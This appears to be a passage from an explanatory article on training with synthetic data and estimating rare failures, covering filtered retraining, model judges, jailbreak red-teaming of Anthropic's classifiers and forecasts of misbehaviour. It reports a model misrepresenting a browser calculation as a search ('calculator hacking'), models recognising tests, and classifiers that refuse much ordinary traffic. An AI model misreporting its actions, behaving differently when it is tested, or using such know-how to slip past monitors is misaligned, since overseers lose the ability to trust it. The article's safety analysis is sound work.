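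Filtering with an exact verifier can also make rare cases rarer. Suppose 950 of 1,000 problems are of a common type that the model solves 80% of the time, and 50 are of a rare type that it solves 10% of the time. Filtering leaves 760 common solutions and five rare ones, so the rare share falls from 5% to 0.7%. Every remaining answer is correct, but the next model is trained on few examples of the type that the first model solved least often. Making more attempts at the rare problems would correct the balance, if the developer knows which they are.

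### When the judge is another model

Many tasks have no such test. A summary or a picture can be good in many ways, so developers often use a second model to judge the output. That model makes errors too, and a more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge. When Feng and colleagues filtered news summaries written by the language model Llama-2, using the stronger Llama-3 to select summaries gave worse results than using Llama-2 itself.

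*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines how an imperfect verifier affects a model over many rounds of retraining. In the paper's linear model, the verifier accepts data that roughly agree with its own estimate of the true coefficients. This filtering helps at first because it removes noise, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's estimate, whether or not that estimate is right. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges, but not the estimate it converges to.

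An experiment with handwritten digits shows the early benefit. A generator trained on only 500 real images improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining, until its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the filter, its output degraded badly. The verifier used for filtering supplied knowledge that the 500 images lacked, so the result is consistent with the information limit that particle physicists describe.

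The later decline has also appeared in practice. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), a language model learned mathematical reasoning from its own answers, filtered by a reward model (a model trained to score answers). When every round used the same amount of data, performance improved and then fell. Increasing the amount each round made the model more resistant to this decline, though very long training still caused some.

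A verifier with biased estimates of severity would be especially harmful for extremes. If it rejects hurricanes as strong as the strongest real ones, repeated filtering would give the generator the same bias. The verifier would then accept the generator's output, but this check would be circular because the generator's bias came from the verifier.

### How filtering for quality removes rare cases

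A filter that favours typical examples can discard rare ones as errors. Suppose a filter discards only the 5% of values furthest from the centre of a normal distribution, and the next model fits a normal distribution to the rest. The new distribution's standard deviation is 0.87 of the original. Values more than three of the original standard deviations above the mean fall from 1 in 740 to about 1 in 3,500, and after five rounds to about one in a billion. Filtering narrows the distribution far faster than finite sampling does, and more data would not slow this narrowing.

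Qiao and colleagues prove that such a filter can remove the protection that accumulation provides. They assume normally distributed data, a filter that keeps a fixed share of samples near a single target, and a starting point close enough to that target. Under these assumptions, the average moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even though the original data stay in the training set. The variance falls as a power of the number of rounds, quickly at first and then more slowly.

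The experiments cover the case where nobody has a complete reference, such as when hospitals each see only some kinds of patient. Ten parties held different parts of an image collection, and a filter kept a quarter of the generated images in each round. The table shows results after ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, when the filter compared generated images with one party's unbalanced collection. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

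| Selection | FID | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Nearest to the centre of the local images | 116 | 0.35 |
| Matching the variation in the local images | 115 | 0.47 |
| Best method using all parties' images | 71 | 0.58 |

When each party's collection was unrepresentative, choosing images at random did better than filtering for those most like the local ones. The same filters helped when the collections were representative. They also improved image quality on a collection of faces, where a partial reference is less misleading because faces resemble each other. The remedy was to pool information from all ten parties without sharing the images themselves, which works only if some party has the rare cases.

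Filtering doesn't always harm rare content. In the radiology study, when 25% of the data was real, filtered reports kept 65% of the original density of medical terms, compared with 49% for unfiltered ones. The effect of filtering depends on whether the filter's reference includes the unusual cases and whether the data's main fault is error or lack of variety.

### Better-looking images, worse training data

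Human preferences can act as a filter before anyone generates a training set. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They used each model to generate 500 pictures for each of 200 kinds of object, with only the object's name as the prompt. They then trained the same type of image classifier on each model's pictures and tested it on real photographs and on new images from the same model.

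| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

Newer models generally followed prompts better and made more attractive pictures, but classifiers trained on those pictures did worse on real ones. The decline was not perfectly steady, as the Lumina 2.0 results show. The last column shows a circular check, in which the generator with the worst training data had one of the highest scores on its own images.

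To find out why, Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured density, which is high when generated images cluster near real ones, and coverage, the share of real images with a generated one nearby. Many of the weaker generators had high density and low coverage. Their images looked realistic individually but repeated a narrow range of views, often with the object centred against a plain or blurred background. Fine textures were also less realistic than overall shapes.

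The researchers used a language model to describe each real training photograph, then generated a picture from the description. These longer prompts made the pictures more varied and the classifiers more accurate, especially with the newest generators, though textures improved little. But the variety comes from real photographs, which a developer who lacks rare examples doesn't have.

The study covers everyday objects and does not measure rare cases separately. It also used the same settings for most generators, and other settings might suit the newer ones better. Still, a generator that leaves out many ordinary views of a teapot is unlikely to cover the unusual ones.

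### One generation or many

A large loss can occur after a single round of training on generated data, as it did with the text-to-image classifiers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found similarly with molecules that when new data replaced old, most of the damage came in the first round of synthetic training, with little further decline. In the medical study, classifiers trained on 5,000 synthetic X-rays were worse at detecting lung lesions and fractures than those trained on 5,000 real ones. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones brought no consistent improvement.

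With only one generation of model, the developer can compare the generator directly with real data and correct its more common errors, as Martin and colleagues did by fine-tuning on ERA5. Over further generations, a tolerable error can grow. The FID of generated X-rays rose from 23 in the first generation to 51, 79 and 116 in the next three. Each later generator learned from images that were already worse, and comparing it only with the previous generator would have missed most of the accumulated error.

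Testing one generation of training can sometimes predict the results of several. Zhang and colleagues measured how generators responded to different mixtures of training data in a single round, then used those measurements to forecast the risk of losing a rare category's typical core after six rounds. For nine of the ten types of generator tested on simple two-dimensional data, the average error was 3 to 6 percentage points. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from round to round, it was 16 points. The method requires a known rare category with enough real examples to define its core, so it can't be applied to an unprecedented storm.

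Developers also need to know how many generations of models came before their data. A climate scientist can record that a dataset came from one emulator trained on ERA5, but web text seldom comes with such a record, and Shumailov and colleagues see no clear way to track generated content at that scale. They suggest that developers share information about where their data came from, and that access to original human data be preserved.

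## Model-written examples of rare harms

AI developers also need examples of rare harms, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon. Very few real conversations contain such a request, and collecting more would mean waiting for people to attempt something dangerous. Developers therefore have language models write the examples.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The system's classifiers monitor a chatbot's conversations and block dangerous ones.

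### From written rules to a classifier

The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. It names forbidden kinds of content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and permitted kinds, such as explanations of school chemistry. Without the permitted kinds, the classifier would block too many harmless questions. The next steps are:

1. A language model with no training in refusing harmful requests writes requests in every category.
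2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
4. Automated tools translate and reword the examples and apply known techniques for getting past safeguards.
5. The developers fine-tune two classifiers on the results, together with harmless text from contractors. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

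Developers also get the labels from this process, since they know which kind of text they asked for. In Anthropic's 2026 version, a large classifier trained this way scores the examples, and a classifier that needs much less compute learns from the scores. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier that anyone can download, uses a similar method.

Model-written examples can also train the main model to refuse. But in Anthropic's preliminary experiments, fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it in new settings, such as code instead of text. The company therefore chose to use separate classifiers.

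### Synthetic tests and human testers

The automated test used thousands of attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons, disguised in ways absent from the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts on its own and 95% with the classifiers. This is a large improvement, but the attempts only varied the wording of the same ten questions. Sharma and colleagues also set the blocking thresholds to catch as many of their test attempts as possible. If they used the held-out attempts to set them, the 95% is somewhat too high.

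About 183 human testers had spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an earlier prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. They were looking for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a product. The later version, which scored 95%, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, though these testers had not attacked it.

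Results on synthetic and human attempts can differ widely. When Claude had only its refusal training, 86% of the synthetic attempts succeeded, compared with about 14% of a sample of the human ones. The researchers had removed synthetic attempts that failed on an unguarded model, while human testers often changed a question so much that the answer no longer counted as harmful. Adding both prototype classifiers reduced the success rate on the human sample to 0.5%.

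*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each answer together with the request. A first stage that takes little compute checks every conversation using the guarded model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% to a stronger classifier. The table compares four designs. A method counts as a serious weakness if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

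| Design | Serious weaknesses found | Testers' attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest rate of weaknesses, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal about 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would reveal one or none about 12% of the time. The result also depends on who does the testing. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

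### False alarms on real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on real traffic for a month and compared its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the older figure was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for a system with different rules. Within the newer study, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%. The reduction in computation is clearer. The classifiers now add about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*.

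When real cases are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 95% of those and flags 0.05% of the rest. In ten million conversations, it would flag 95 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. It would also miss five dangerous ones, too few to detect from the refusal rate.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more recent classifier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. It then rewrote the rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85%. The announcement says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use content, but gives no miss rate.

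### Shared blind spots

Language models may write the training examples, label them, write the test and judge the answers. If these models were trained on similar text, they may all miss the same dangers. Neither the training data nor the test would then include those dangers, and the judge might pass an answer that contained one.

Suppose 5% of real dangerous requests are of a kind that no model in the process recognises, and the classifier catches 99% of the others. The synthetic test would show a catch rate of 99%, but the true rate would be 94%.

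Anthropic's judge had this kind of limitation. It scored answers against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, so harmful information that the unguarded model couldn't provide would earn no points. The judge could also make the safeguard look worse than it was, because the testers with the highest-scoring reports had mostly exploited weaknesses in the scoring rather than in the classifiers.

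Using a different model as judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that model judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities grow. If two judges each miss a share m of harmful answers, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

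With m at 10%, both judges miss 1% of harmful answers if their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues found a similar effect among their classifiers. Two separate language-model classifiers ranked attacks more similarly to each other than to the classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. Combining the internal-activity classifier with a language-model classifier blocked the most attacks. However, all of the classifiers learned from the same kind of synthetic data, so they could all miss a danger that is absent from it.

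Another remedy is to assign labels without using a model. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which covers sorting legal messages, describes a program that draws up a specification for each message and derives the labels by fixed rules before the text is written. The developers also check that a simple classifier cannot guess the label from superficial features such as length. Rule-based labelling works better for a deadline or a type of legal act than for harmfulness, which can depend on details that no specification lists.

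### Agreement with human labels

Comparing a model judge with people is the most direct check, but raw agreement can mislead when harm is rare. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses. Most of the responses were safe, so the judges would have agreed on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

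κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two judges' agreement, measured by κ, was 0.67, where 1 is perfect. They disagreed on 12 responses, and each labeled only about 20 unsafe, so they agreed on just over half of the responses that at least one of them labeled unsafe. One judge agreed more closely with a human, reaching a κ of 0.86 on 185 responses chosen to include more unsafe ones.

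Human labels are uncertain too. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), model judges and people gave the same 1-to-5 severity score to 84.7% of the reasoning samples, while people agreed with one another on 80.9%. The check covered only 80 examples.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that model judges were fairly reliable on open violence but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. Different judges often disagreed about the same answer.

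High agreement with human labels on a balanced sample is weak evidence of how well a judge detects rare harms. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% agreement between human labels and the majority vote of three model judges, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. If a judge were right 94% of the time on both kinds, and one response in 1,000 were harmful, the judge would raise about 64 false alarms for every harmful response it caught.

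### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose that a safeguard passes 3,000 representative trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3,000, or about 1 in 1,000

If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, which would still allow 1,000 failures a day across a million similar requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If the judge detects only half of all failures, the bound from 3,000 trials doubles to 1 in 500. The bound doesn't cover failures on kinds of requests that the trials leave out.

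Trying each request once can also miss failures, because a language model's answers vary. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times at random, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of this increase could come from errors by the judge. Even if every answer were safe, a judge that mislabeled safe answers as harmful at a rate of one in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests.

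Angell and colleagues estimate such probabilities with less computation by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting them, much as AI+RES reweights its heat waves. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

### Forecasting the worst request

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply extreme value theory to the same problem. For each test request they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

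ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share S of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one request in n should exceed is then

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and the corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−Q)). In effect, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the first two rows fix the line and the others extend it.

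| Requests (n) | Score Q(n) | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.07 | 5.4% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. When they extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true highest probability. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did. That margin is wide, since with a forecast of 1% the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

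Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. A smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term also gave accurate forecasts.

The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data, that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and that users don't change their requests in response to the model. The experiments tested only the first assumption, and only up to 900 times the size of the test set. A language model wrote all the requests for each substance from the same instructions, so the test and "deployment" sets came from the same distribution by design.

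Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT and that WildChat, a public collection, labeled "toxic". They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, a mild stand-in for serious harm. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

A change in users can't explain this, because the researchers split the same messages at random into test and deployment sets. One possible cause is that the tail bends away from the line. Another is that the small set happens to lack a rare kind of message, as a short rainfall record may lack hurricanes.

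Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial tasks, this training reduced the squared error on new cases by factors of 14 to 60. The reduction was smaller on the real messages, with a median factor of 3.3 for one small model.

### Forecasts against deployment records

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with what happened after release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they repeated the count on real traffic. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

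Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rate. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by at least 1.5 times, the method predicted the direction correctly in 92% of comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was correct in 54%. Even real prompts can therefore misrepresent ordinary use if developers select them for difficulty.

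For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst forecast, which was 21 times too low, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. The error came mainly from differences between the test system and the live one, which OpenAI's engineers may be able to fix.

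The check is also partly circular, because the same model graders counted misbehaviour before and after release. If they miss half the cases both times, the forecast will still look accurate.

Artificial tests also look different from real use. When asked whether records came from tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of conventional test records and 5.4% of real conversations as tests. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. This alone doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests, but its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2–26.8% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. Conversations continued from real ones were much closer to real traffic on these measures.

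For coding tasks, a second model had to simulate the responses of files and online services. When it had enough background information, another model failed to tell its simulations from real responses about half the time, as would happen if the simulations were perfect. But the simulating and judging models were both GPT-5.4, so they could make the same mistakes about what real responses look like.

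Sampling conversations is still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. On those assumptions, the result rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. They note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

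### No conservation laws, and users who adapt

Researchers can use conservation laws to check whether a generated storm is physically possible, but no such laws apply to a generated conversation. Whether an answer is dangerous depends on rules that people wrote and may change, as Anthropic did for biology. There is also no simulation based on known laws that could supply a large reference set of dangerous requests, the way PlaSim can supply thousands of years of simulated weather.

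Unlike storms, people also adapt to the system being tested. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 gets past a classifier. A test of 3,000 random attempts would probably find no failures. But someone who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of finding at least one that worked, and could then reuse or share it. Among people who knew the method, the classifier's failure rate could rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%, so a return period calculated from past requests would no longer apply.

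Developers have some advantages over climate scientists. They can pay people to attack the system, and a popular chatbot produces more conversations in a day than most tests contain. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecast continuously from real traffic, which would reduce its dependence on synthetic requests. When testers find a weakness, developers can retrain the classifier on examples of it within weeks. But retraining changes the safeguard, so a clean record from the old version is only partial evidence about the new one.
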